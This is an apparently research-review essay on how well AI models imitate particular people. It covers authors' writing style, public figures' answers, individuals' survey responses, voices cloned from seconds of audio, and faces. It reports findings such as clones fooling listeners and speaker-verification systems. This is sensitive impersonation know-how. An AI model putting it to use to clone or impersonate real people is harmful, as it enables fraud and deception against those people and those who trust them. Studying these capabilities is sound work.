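Wang and colleagues' main experiment covered 400 ordinary authors and six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. For each of about 40,000 real texts, another model wrote a summary of the content. The model under test then wrote a new text from the summary and five random samples of the author's other writing. As a comparison, four of the models also wrote from the summary alone. The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash were among the best:

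| Genre | Authors | Real texts with the author in the software's top five | Imitations with five samples | Texts from the summary alone | Imitations verified as the author's | Summary-only texts verified as the author's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 50 | 95% | 92% | 88% | 97% | 94% |
| Emails | 150 | 80% | 60% | 29% | 96% | 86% |
| Online forums | 100 | 90% | 36% | 19% | 66% | 53% |
| Blogs | 100 | 96% | 44% | 20% | 21% | 10% |

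The model scored almost as well on news without seeing any of the journalist's writing as it did with samples. Journalists tend to cover particular subjects, so the software can often identify them from the topic. The gain from adding samples is a better measure of how well the model imitated style. For attribution, that gain was only 4 percentage points in news, compared with 16 in forums, 25 in blogs and 31 in emails. Even with samples, the imitations in the last three genres were much harder to attribute to the right author than real texts were.

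Accuracy hardly changed as the number of samples rose from two to ten. When the researchers chose samples on the same topic as the text to be written, attribution accuracy for emails fell from 69% to 36%, averaged over three models. They suggest that a narrow selection shows less of the variation in an author's style. Variety also helped with the invented biographies, although in this test the models only read the samples and did not train on them.

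Newer models have not done much better. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models available in January 2026 on 100 Amazon reviewers. They gave each model three of a reviewer's reviews, about 2,100 words in total, and asked for a review of a different type of product. They then compared the new review with the old ones using LUAR, a network that turns texts into embeddings that reflect authorship, and measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the embeddings. In their benchmark, the average distance was 0.20 between two reviews by one person and 0.37 between two by different people. A threshold of 0.265 best separated the two groups, and an imitation succeeded if its distance was below that.

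| Model | Average distance | Successful imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.30 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.44 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 1.5% |

Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 most consistent reviewers out of 2,144, which should have favoured the models. Any two real reviews by the same reviewer in this group had a distance below 0.265. Yet most of the models' reviews were further from the target's writing than a stranger's review typically is.

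Gemini 3 Pro's higher score came largely from copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched sentences in the samples, while the reviewers' own texts had 58 such matches with each other. It also adapted sentences, for example replacing "the Proctor-Silex" with "the off-brand torture device" in a complaint it otherwise barely changed. The second prompt forbade copying, but Gemini still produced 690 exact matches. Claude Opus 4.5 copied less than the reviewers repeated themselves, so its score of 2.5% is better evidence of imitation than Gemini's 32.5%.

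The models also have recognisable styles of their own. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier to tell the six models and the human reviewers apart, and it was right about 87% of the time. Many of its most useful features were contractions such as "I've" and "don't". Several of these appear twice in the feature list, probably once with a straight apostrophe and once with a curly one. If so, part of the difference is typography, which an impersonator could easily correct.

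*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) measured how strongly a model's own style affects its imitations, using 50 bloggers and 1,000 texts by the open model Qwen 3. It compared posts five at a time with LUAR. The average similarity was 0.756 between posts by the same blogger and 0.626 between posts by different bloggers. Qwen's texts had a similarity to the target blogger of 0.484 without any information about the person and 0.508 with five sample posts. The samples therefore closed only about 9% of the gap between the model's default style and the blogger's own, and the imitations were still less like the blogger than another blogger's posts were. Imitations by a second open model, GLM-4, also scored below the average for different bloggers.

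However, Qwen did adapt its writing to each blogger in a consistent way. When LUAR compared the generated texts only with each other, it distinguished texts for the same blogger from texts for different bloggers with an AUC of 0.918, where 0.5 is chance. Some of this may reflect topic, because Qwen worked from summaries of each blogger's posts. When LUAR compared the generated texts with real posts by the right or wrong blogger, the AUC was 0.632, so the adaptation only slightly increased the resemblance to the actual person.

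Small differences in the prompt can change a test's result. Sawant found that a judging model rated 50% of Qwen's texts as possibly written by the target blogger when the prompt included the first sentence of the blogger's real post, even without any other samples. Replacing that sentence with a neutral summary reduced the share to 22%. A study that takes its prompts from the author's writing may therefore greatly overestimate how well a model imitates people.

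*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about GPT-4o. The model's imitations failed to deceive established verification systems under several kinds of prompt. But Gupta and Ishihara also cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which attacks designed to defeat verification software succeeded in up to 78% of impersonation attempts. Such attacks can exploit weaknesses in the software, so their success does not show that they would convince a reader who knows the author.

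### Consistency, distinctiveness and parody

Gupta and Ishihara compared each reviewer's average imitation distance with how much that reviewer's own texts varied. Five of the six models imitated more consistent reviewers significantly more closely, with rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.66. The correlation for DeepSeek was weaker and not statistically significant.

Part of this relationship may come from how the researchers measured it. They calculated both consistency and success from LUAR embeddings, and a single generated review can't be close to all of someone's reviews if those are far apart. But they studied only very consistent people, and a wider range of reviewers might have shown a stronger relationship. The result is plausible in any case, because three samples are a better guide to a fourth text when the writer's style varies little.

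A reviewer's distinctiveness did not predict how closely they could be imitated. The researchers measured distinctiveness as the distance from a reviewer's average embedding to those of the most similar other reviewers. Its correlations with imitation distance were between −0.16 and 0.15, and none was statistically significant. This counts against the idea that an unusual style is generally easier to reproduce, at least for product reviews.

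The result depends on what counts as success. Gupta and Ishihara required an imitation to be close to the target, but allowed it to be closer to someone else. DeepMatch, which studied artists, applied a stricter rule that the imitation must be closer to the target than to anyone else. Under that rule, distinctive writers would probably have an advantage, as distinctive faces do with human viewers. The distance between a writer's style and the model's own may also matter. Someone who already writes like a chatbot should be easy to imitate even if their style is ordinary, but the study did not measure this effect separately.

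A parody exaggerates a few recognisable habits, so it may score well on a test that counts those habits. For example, a model told that a writer is known for rhetorical questions may put one in every paragraph, though the writer does not. In Sawant's study, a model read ten of each blogger's posts, listed five distinctive traits and checked for them in other texts. Texts that Qwen wrote from a written description of the blogger's style had 54% of the traits, compared with 43% for the bloggers' own posts. There was no corresponding improvement when the texts were measured with LUAR.

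Sawant's simpler explanation is that the description and the list of traits both came from using a model to find the same kind of feature, so the test partly measured whether Qwen followed instructions. The list was also unreliable, since repeated attempts to list the same blogger's traits produced quite different ones. The trait score, LUAR and a comparison of common words such as "the" and "of" were almost uncorrelated. Good results on a checklist of traits are therefore weak evidence that a model can write like a particular person.

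Sustaining a style may depend on habits that such lists leave out. Gupta and Ishihara found that people reused their own phrases across reviews of unrelated products more than most models reused those phrases when imitating them. A model can evoke a jokey reviewer with one good joke, but a reader who knows the reviewer may also expect their stock phrases.

### Well-known writers, prompting and fine-tuning

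Novelists provide a different test because the training data probably contains much of their own prose, not just their names. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The prompt contained 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline for a passage of up to 450 words. Writers from leading American creative-writing programmes were paid $75 per excerpt to do the same task.

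Readers then saw one human imitation and one generated imitation beside the author's original passage, and chose which better captured the author's style. They did not know which imitation was generated. The readers were 28 of the trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers.

The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books, leaving out the original passages used in the test. Each copy wrote one excerpt, which was compared with three human imitations.

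Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which can make preferences sound stronger than they are. If readers choose the generated text with probability p, the odds of choosing it are p/(1 − p) and the odds of choosing the human text are (1 − p)/p. The ratio of the two is:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The trained readers' odds ratio of 8.16 for the fine-tuned models therefore corresponds to p = 0.74, or about three choices in four, rather than eight in nine. The same conversion gives these percentages:

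| Readers | Chose prompted models for style | Chose fine-tuned models for style | Chose prompted models for quality | Chose fine-tuned models for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 74% | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 80% | 57% | 70% |

Prompted imitations did not satisfy expert readers, even though the authors are famous and the models were given 20 excerpts. This suggests that appearing often in the training data doesn't guarantee that a writer can be imitated convincingly. General readers found the prompted imitations as faithful as the human ones, but their agreement with each other on style was only 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 for the trained writers. A result near 50% from such readers may mean that they couldn't judge the style, not that the human and prompted imitations were equally good.

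Fine-tuning changed the result, perhaps partly because it removes the model's own habits as well as teaching it the author's. A commercial AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, excerpts with higher detection scores were less popular with the trained readers, and clichés explained about 16% of this link. To separate the two effects, researchers could fine-tune a model on one novelist and test how well it imitates another.

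The study compared generated passages with those of skilled imitators, so it does not show that readers would mistake the generated ones for the author's. Sounding more like Rushdie than a creative-writing student does is easier than passing for Rushdie. The excerpts were also short, partly because the researchers thought that models of the time could not keep a long narrative coherent. A model might reproduce enough of an author's mannerisms to fill a page but start repeating them over a chapter, which a 450-word test would not reveal.

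The generated excerpts won more than half of the style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors. The win rate had almost no relationship with the size of an author's complete works. The improvement over prompting was also unrelated to size, with a correlation below 0.1.

This does not mean that a few pages would be enough, because even the smallest body of work had about 0.9 million tokens (words or pieces of words), several hundred times what Gupta and Ishihara supplied. The largest had about 11 million. These counts are inferred from the researchers' estimated total cost of $25 to $276 per author, which includes $3 for generating text, and a training price of $25 per million tokens. More text seems to stop helping somewhere below a million tokens, but the figures can't show where. Each author's win rate also depends on only one generated excerpt, so an unusually good or bad one could hide a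 modest effect of size.

The researchers also did not measure how often each author occurred in GPT-4o's original training data. The size of an author's complete works is a poor substitute for that measurement, because a famous writer with three short books might appear more often, through copies, quotations and reviews, than a less famous one with twenty novels.

### A philosopher and guests on a debate programme

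Imitating a thinker involves arguments as well as style. In an early test, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 model, on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his theories of consciousness and free will. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), they asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. For each question, people tried to pick out Dennett's answer from a set of five, four of which were by the model.

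Guessing would give a success rate of 20%. Experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time and readers of philosophy blogs 48%, while people without this background did little better than chance. If experts either recognised the answer or guessed at random, a success rate of 51% means that they recognised it about 39% of the time:

(0.51 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.39

The result is striking for such an old model. However, the experts had to find one real answer among four imitations, so a single good imitation could mislead them even if the other three were poor. The study therefore shows that the model could sometimes produce a convincing answer, but not that it did so reliably. The difference between experts and other people also shows that a lay reader's approval is weak evidence that a model has captured someone's reasoning.

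Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, used only lay readers. They took 520 answers from 112 guests on *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which a panel answers questions from the audience. Half of the guests were politicians, and the rest included journalists, business people and doctors. GPT-4 Turbo answered the same questions after reading the first paragraph of each guest's Wikipedia article, without any samples of how the guest spoke.

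A representative sample of 948 British adults judged the answers without knowing that any came from a model. Those who saw one answer at a time rated the generated answers as more authentic than the real ones, by 0.66 standard deviations. When they saw both answers side by side, the difference fell to 0.22. They also found the generated answers much more coherent and relevant.

Part of this advantage probably comes from comparing the model's polished text with transcripts of live speech. The guests said phrases like "I think" far more often, while the model used a wider vocabulary and repeated more words from the question. A classifier could tell real answers from generated ones with 89% accuracy. The readers did not treat these differences as signs of an impostor, and may even have thought the more fluent answers were the real ones.

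Readers judged that about half of the generated answers differed in meaning from the real answer and only about a third were similar. How similar an answer was had little relationship with how authentic it seemed, so a model can attribute an unfamiliar position to a public figure without making readers suspicious.

To check that readers would not accept any answer as authentic, Herbold and colleagues attached some real answers to randomly chosen guests. Readers rated these 0.46 standard deviations less authentic. But a random swap may attribute a doctor's answer to a Conservative minister, which readers could reject without knowing anything about either person. Swapping answers between two politicians of the same party would test whether readers recognise the individual. Without such a test, the experiment is good evidence that a model can sound like a plausible politician of a given party,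 but weaker evidence that it can sound like a particular one. In that respect, the model's answers may be closer to identity fabrication than to identity memorization.

### Predicting private individuals' answers

When a person has published nothing, researchers can test whether a model answers questions as that person would. They call such a simulation a digital twin. It reproduces opinions and personality rather than style, and usually relies entirely on information the person supplies.

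*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a study led by Olivier Toubia, introduced a dataset for building twins of people from their answers to more than 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the dataset contains 2,058 Americans' responses to personality tests, reasoning problems, economic choices and questions about product prices. The same paper reports that the twins were about 72% accurate on questions they had not seen, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers later. *Twin-2K-500* also cites an earlier version of a study by Park and colleagues, in which twins based on interviews reached 85% relative to people's own consistency.

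These ratios need a better comparison than random guessing before they can be read as near-perfect imitation. If 90% of people give the same answer to a question, a program that has no information about any individual can be right 90% of the time by always giving that answer. A later version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which uses Claude Opus 5.5, includes this comparison. A program interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions, and they also completed surveys. Claude then predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes. The researchers removed questions that overlapped closely with the interview or with one another.

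Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. Dividing a method's accuracy by this figure gives the kind of ratio that the earlier studies report. A stricter measure starts from the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer:

share of gap closed = (accuracy − 59.3%) / (79.5% − 59.3%)

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Divided by 79.5% | Share of gap closed |
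|---|---|---|---|
| None, most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| A paragraph they wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

Knowing someone's age, gender, race and politics therefore added almost nothing to knowing what most people say. This comparison slightly disadvantages the model, because the most common answers came from the same participants, while Claude was not given other people's answers. But using the most common answers from a public survey instead was still 56.3% accurate on the questions that also appeared in the study.

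Detailed information improved accuracy, but a random fifth of the interview transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words in full, gave 67.1%, compared with 69.4% for the whole transcript. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, so the model mostly used what people said rather than how they said it. The answer appeared directly in the interview for about one question in ten and could be inferred for about four in ten. For example, the model could infer that a full-time student probably did not have a supervisor at work.

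A twin can also be accurate on average while describing a type of person rather than the individual. *Twin-2K-500* led to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), in which twins and the people they were modeled on answered the same new questions. Park and colleagues repeated several tests from this line of work by Peng, Toubia and others. Simulations based on demographics agreed with a simulation of nobody in particular 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. When the simulations used interviews and survey answers, they agreed with the simulation of nobody in particular 64% of the time and with the actual person 73% of the time.

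This is the closest these studies come to measuring how distinctive a person's opinions are. A model can easily predict someone who holds the usual views for their age and party, even from a stereotype, but someone with an unusual combination of views needs to supply the information that sets them apart. However, *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) points out that broader data does not by itself make a digital twin faithful. It uses a program to find which of a person's earlier answers should influence a prediction about prices.

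Actions were harder to predict than opinions. Park and colleagues' participants played five games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When participants played again, their own choices differed by only 0.21. The twins tended to choose the option that earned the most money, even with two-hour interviews.

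## Copying a voice or face from samples the user supplies

A model can reproduce the voice or face of someone who never appeared in its training data. It learns how voices or faces vary by training on thousands of other people, and a short sample from the user specifies which one to produce.

Suppose voices differed only in pitch, speed and breathiness. A few seconds of a stranger's speech would be enough to estimate all three, and a model that had learned to speak with any combination of these could then read any text in that voice. Real voices vary in many more ways, but singling out one person still takes little information. The answers to 33 yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, people, more than are alive. A good likeness needs finer detail, but a five-second recording with 16,000 measurements per second contains 80,000 numbers. Most of them reflect the words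 rather than the speaker, but the rest still contain plenty of information about the voice.

A recording or photograph supplies the details of a person's voice or face when the model is used, so the model needs to have learned only the general pattern of voices or faces, not each person's. With such a sample, it no longer matters how often the person appears in the training data or how often those examples are duplicated.

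### How models use a sample

Speech models use the sample in two main ways. *Zero-Shot TTS With Enhanced Audio Prompts* (2026) compares a system of each kind. In StyleTTS2, an encoder network reduces the recording to a compact description of the voice, and another network generates speech from the new text in a voice that fits the description. F5-TTS treats the recording as the surviving part of a longer one and fills in the missing part with speech that fits both the text and the surviving sound.

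The second approach works because such models learn by reconstructing a hidden part of a recording from the transcript and the rest of the sound. The hidden part almost always has the same voice as the rest, so the model reduces its error by continuing in that voice. After training on many speakers, it can do the same with a new one. It also tends to continue anything else that stays constant in the recording, such as an echo or a speaker's bad mood.

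An image model that takes a reference photograph receives a numerical description of it together with the prompt. Training on several pictures of each person can teach the model to keep a face the same while changing the pose or the light. But the model has to guess whatever the photograph doesn't show. For a woman photographed from the front with her mouth closed, it bases her profile and teeth on what is usual for similar faces.

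Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Most people who fine-tune an image model on one person use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is one of the network's matrices, and B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain 16,000 numbers in total, or 1.6% as many. This small addition can be enough because the model can already draw faces and only has to learn to connect a name with one of them. The fine-tuned model then produces images of the person from the name alone, as if it had learned the face in its original training, although the likeness comes from the supplied photographs.

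### Whether listeners hear the same person

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a product from ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company. They made each clone from only two of the speaker's recorded responses to prompts. They then played pairs of clips with different words to 304 listeners and asked whether both clips came from the same person. The listeners did not know that some voices were generated.

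The median listener answered "same" for 100% of pairs when both clips were real and came from one speaker, and for 83% when one clip was a clone. The median was 11% for two real speakers with similar voices, so listeners were not accepting every pair. These percentages are coarse because each listener heard only about seven pairs of each type on average (83% is five out of six). The share of listeners who answered "same" every time may be a clearer measure. It was 59% for real pairs from one speaker and 27% for pairs with a clone.

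Acceptance was lower in a newer test, for both real recordings and clones. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures. The real recordings came from interviews and podcasts and averaged 11.6 seconds. A commercial system, Sonic 3, made each clone from one of these recordings. Listeners heard a fixed recording of the speaker, then a second clip.

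| Second clip | Listeners who heard the same person |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| A different recording of the speaker | 69% |
| A clone of the speaker | 59% |
| A different speaker | 26% |
| A clone of a different speaker | 27% |

The drop from 91% to 69% involves no AI. Listeners often mistook one speaker for two when the microphone, mood or occasion changed, much as the British students did with photographs of Dutch celebrities. The speakers in Barrington and colleagues' study recorded all their clips for one dataset, probably in similar conditions, which would explain why listeners accepted nearly all of the real pairs.

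The fairest standard for a clone is therefore the real recording used as its sample. Listeners accepted those recordings as the same speaker 69% of the time and the clones 59% of the time. Both figures include some listeners who would accept any similar voice. In pairs of different speakers, who always shared a gender, age bracket and type of American accent, about a quarter of listeners still heard one person. Subtracting these false matches leaves 43 percentage points for real recordings and 32 for clones, so by this measure the clones conveyed about three-quarters as much of the speaker's identity as real recordings did.

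Tang and Groh also mixed voice clones of two speakers in varying proportions. Listeners accepted the voice as the first speaker's in 24% of mixtures that contained at most a tenth of that speaker's voice, 37% of roughly equal mixtures and 50% of mixtures that contained over nine-tenths. Acceptance rose gradually, with no sharp threshold.

The two studies also used different kinds of speakers. Recordings of public figures are common online, so Sonic 3 might have trained on some of the voices it cloned. That is much less likely for Barrington and colleagues' volunteers, so their study is better evidence that a sample is enough to clone a voice. However, the listeners in both studies mostly did not know the voices. In *VIPBench*, they failed to identify the first speaker in 78% of trials, even with four names to choose from.

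In a larger study, *From One Stolen Utterance*, Wang, Chen and colleagues gave five cloning systems a single recording of at most 15 seconds from each of more than 7,000 people. The clones deceived 30 human listeners more than 68% of the time and passed most of the automatic speaker-verification systems tested. The researchers note that earlier studies had used speakers from the cloning model's training data or had needed between five minutes and an hour of speech. So people mostly no longer need to be in the training data, or to have recorded a lot of speech, for a model to clone their voices convincingly.

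### Whether a clone sounds human

A voice clone can sound human without sounding like the person it copies. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested only whether clones sound human. They used ElevenLabs to clone 40 speakers from about four minutes of speech each, and the same company's software to generate 40 voices that were not copies of anyone's. Fifty listeners in each experiment judged whether single sentences came from a human or from AI.

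When listeners heard clones and real recordings together, they judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the recordings to be human, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their average d′ was 0.10, close to guessing. In a separate experiment that paired the same real recordings with the invented voices, listeners judged 81% of the recordings and 41% of the invented voices to be human. Listeners are apparently less likely to judge a real recording human when they also hear good clones. When Lavan and colleagues mixed all three types in one test, listeners judged 72% of the real recordings, 70% of the clones and 39% of the invented voices to be human.

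Barrington and colleagues asked 300 other listeners a similar question about clones the researchers had made. The listeners correctly identified 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones.

| Study | Speakers | Listeners | Sample for each clone | Answer counted | Real recordings | Clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 220 | 304 | Two responses to prompts | Same person | 100% (median) | 83% (median) |
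| Tang and Groh | 100 | 1,290 | One recording, about 12 seconds | Same person | 69% | 59% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 220 | 300 | Two responses to prompts | Real voice | 67% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 40 | 50 | About 4 minutes | Human voice | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with invented voices | 40 | 50 | About 4 minutes | Human voice | 72% | 70% |

Lavan and colleagues' longer samples may have produced better clones, but their editing probably helped too. They removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the real and generated recordings, and excluded recordings with reading mistakes. Barrington and colleagues left such things in. All their listeners correctly classified six clips, which were all real and contained mouth clicks, background noise and hesitations such as "um". These listeners were also more accurate with longer clips and with unscripted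 speech, so a prepared message is probably easier to fake than a conversation.

Practice does not seem to make people much better at recognizing AI voices. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to these voices but did not improve detection.

People who know a speaker may judge a cloned voice differently from strangers. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* used recordings and clones of the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these participants and 47 strangers rated the voices for qualities such as trustworthiness and competence. Strangers tended to rate the clones above the recordings. The speakers and their friends rated the clones lower than the recordings or about the same, and gave better ratings to clones that they found closer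 to the original. The researchers suggest that cloning systems push accents and speaking styles towards common norms, which may appeal to strangers but be noticeable to friends. The ratings were of character rather than identity, but they give reason to doubt that a stranger's approval of a clone predicts a friend's.

### How much the length and quality of the sample matter

Most research on sample length uses software instead of listeners to judge how closely a clone matches the speaker. The standard score is the cosine similarity between the speaker embeddings of the sample and of the generated speech (*Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech*, 2025). Tang and Groh compared scores from eleven embedding networks with their listeners' judgments. The best network accounted for 43% of the variation in those judgments. For all eleven, listeners accepted high-scoring clones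 and mixtures less often than the same scores would predict for real recordings. A high similarity score therefore somewhat overstates how convincing a clone is.

A sample of a few seconds is enough for most of the gain in voice similarity. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports that similarity fell sharply with samples under two seconds and stopped improving at about four. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners' average similarity rating rose only slightly with longer samples, from 3.87 for two seconds to 3.94 for four, 4.02 for six and 4.03 for eight, each with a margin of about 0.1.

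In another system, longer samples kept helping. In a test of 30 speakers reported in *RSE-TTS* (2026), the average score rose from 0.378 with three seconds of audio to 0.448 with six, 0.518 with twelve and 0.569 with 24. All 30 speakers scored higher with 24 seconds than with three. The test compared each clone with a separate recording of the speaker, not with the sample itself, so copying the sound of a particular room would not have raised the score. The results may understate the benefit of longer samples, because the system always received a further description of the voice drawn from the full 24 seconds.

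Some levelling off is what statistics would predict. If a speaker's pitch varies from moment to moment with a standard deviation of σ, the error in an average of n independent moments is about

σ / √n

Lengthening the recording from three seconds to twelve halves this error, and halving it again requires a 48-second recording. A longer recording can also capture new features of the voice, such as how the person laughs or asks a question, and the formula does not predict their effect well.

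Longer speech samples can also make a system's output worse. In *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish system tested on four speakers, similarity rose from 0.56 with five seconds of speech to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With 60 seconds, the output was so garbled that transcription software got 47% of the characters wrong, and with two minutes it got 90% wrong.

The quality of the recording can matter as much as its length. Background noise 12 decibels below the speech made Alania-2 skip between 29% and 49% of the words. *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) found that longer samples improved the output for some speakers and worsened it for others. The paper attributes this to how the researchers made the samples, by joining short clips or cutting up long ones, which broke the natural rhythm of the speech. The result is therefore weak evidence against the benefit of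 length, but it suggests that ten seconds of continuous speech is not equivalent to ten seconds of fragments.

In *Zero-Shot TTS With Enhanced Audio Prompts*, removing noise from the sample made the output of both systems clearer but lowered the similarity score. Cleaning may remove some of the voice along with the noise. Or the clones from noisy samples may have scored higher because they reproduced the noise, in which case the clones from cleaned samples may have been just as good.

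### Accents, languages and unusual voices

Accent affects how well a voice clone preserves the speaker's identity, at least for some systems. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents from samples of about 20 seconds. Sixty-seven native Mandarin speakers rated each clone's similarity to the original on a five-point scale.

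Clones of accented speakers received lower ratings. The odds of a higher rating were about 3.7 times as great for standard speakers with AnyVoice and 3.4 times as great with MiniMax. ElevenLabs showed no reliable difference, but its clones received much lower ratings overall. Listeners also found clones easier to understand than the originals, and the improvement was larger for accented speakers. The simplest explanation is that the systems moved the accents towards the standard, which made the speech clearer and the speaker less recognisable.

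Software that compares voices using speaker embeddings did not detect this effect of accent. In one widely used network, the average distance between original and clone was 0.42 for standard speakers and 0.49 for accented ones, but accented speakers' real recordings also differed more from each other. After the researchers subtracted that variation, the distance was about 0.08 for both groups.

One weakness of the comparison is that the accented speech came from a collection of conversations, while the standard speech came from a collection made for speech synthesis. Conversation may be harder to clone than careful speech, whatever the accent. Yang and colleagues also excluded listeners from the accented speakers' own dialect region, who might have been the strictest judges.

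Voice similarity seems to fall modestly when the new speech is in a different language from the sample. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* reports a drop of about 0.05.

Systems differ greatly in how well they clone voices that are rare in training data. In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026) note that speech collections contain very few transgender speakers. They compared speakers who do not identify as cisgender with a group they assumed to be mostly cisgender. Six systems cloned the voices from about ten seconds of speech, and 16 listeners rated the clones of four speakers from each group for similarity on a scale from 0 to 100.

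| System | Speakers who do not identify as cisgender | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 74.7 | 67.8 |
| E2-TTS | 72.1 | 65.2 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 62.6 | 56.1 |
| Zonos | 46.8 | 50.1 |
| XTTS | 42.9 | 55.0 |
| LinaSpeech | 39.9 | 58.9 |

The three systems with the best clones overall did better on the supposedly harder group, while XTTS and LinaSpeech did clearly worse on it. The difference for Zonos was not statistically significant. Francis and colleagues suggest that training data explains the pattern, because F5-TTS and E2-TTS learned from varied spontaneous speech, while XTTS and LinaSpeech learned from people reading aloud. That would fit the idea that a model can only reproduce a person who falls within the variation it has learned. But each group had only four speakers, so one or two unusually easy or difficult voices could have produced much of the difference.

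Speech disorders seem to affect how accurately a clone says its words more than how closely it matches the speaker's voice. *Fairness in Dysarthric Speech Synthesis* (2025) examines clones of people with dysarthria, a condition that weakens or slurs speech. Similarity to the speaker hardly depended on severity, but clones of the most severely affected speakers made disproportionately many errors in their words.

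A speaker's age and gender have little effect on how convincing a voice clone is. Barrington and colleagues tested speakers aged 18 to 75 and found no detectable effect of age on whether listeners heard the same person in both recordings. Listeners answered "same" less often for women than for men, and the researchers suggest that women's voices may be under-represented in the training data. However, they estimated a single gender effect across real pairs and pairs with clones, so women's real recordings may instead have varied more. Wang, Chen and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction, with clones of women succeeding 3.2 percentage points more often than clones of men.

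None of these experiments measured how far each speaker's voice was from the voices in the training data, or compared distinctive voices with ordinary ones from the same group. It is therefore unclear whether distinctive voices are harder to copy convincingly. They may be, because an unusual voice may lie outside the variation that a model has learned. A copy of an ordinary voice can also be less exact, since a quarter of listeners accept even a stranger of the same gender, age bracket and accent as the same person. Testing this would require a model with public training data, so that researchers could measure how far each new speaker's voice is from the nearest voices in that data.

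### Whether a name alone can produce a voice

There is little evidence on whether speech models can recall a real person's voice from a name. The closest is *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), which covers a system that accepts either a recording or the name of a speaker from its training data. When given a name, the system produced speech that was easier for software to transcribe than the clips it was converting, in tests across 21 languages. When it was given a recording, the output was on average 3.3 times as long as it should have been, and 68% of the clips were more than double the proper length.

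This shows that a stored voice can work better than a sample. But the developer attached these names to a fixed set of voices, so they aren't evidence that a model can learn a politician's voice from web pages that mention the politician, as image models do with faces. Models that generate video with sound are more likely to learn to link names with voices, because the captions of their training videos may name the speakers. Researchers could test this with pairs of real and altered names, as Alper and colleagues did for faces, but compare speaker embeddings.

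### Faces from photographs

General image models preserve a face from a photograph less reliably than their realism suggests. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) compares several of them with PHOTA, a system designed to keep a person's identity consistent across pictures. PHOTA had higher identity scores in all three tasks tested, which were generating a new picture of someone, editing an existing one and restoring a damaged one. The general models did particularly badly on new pictures, where they could not carry the face over from an existing image. The benchmark and PHOTA's results come from the same paper, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

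The general models' scores fell substantially as the person took up less of the picture, because a small face shows fewer of the details that distinguish people. A model that produces a good portrait of someone may therefore make the same person unrecognizable in a crowd scene.
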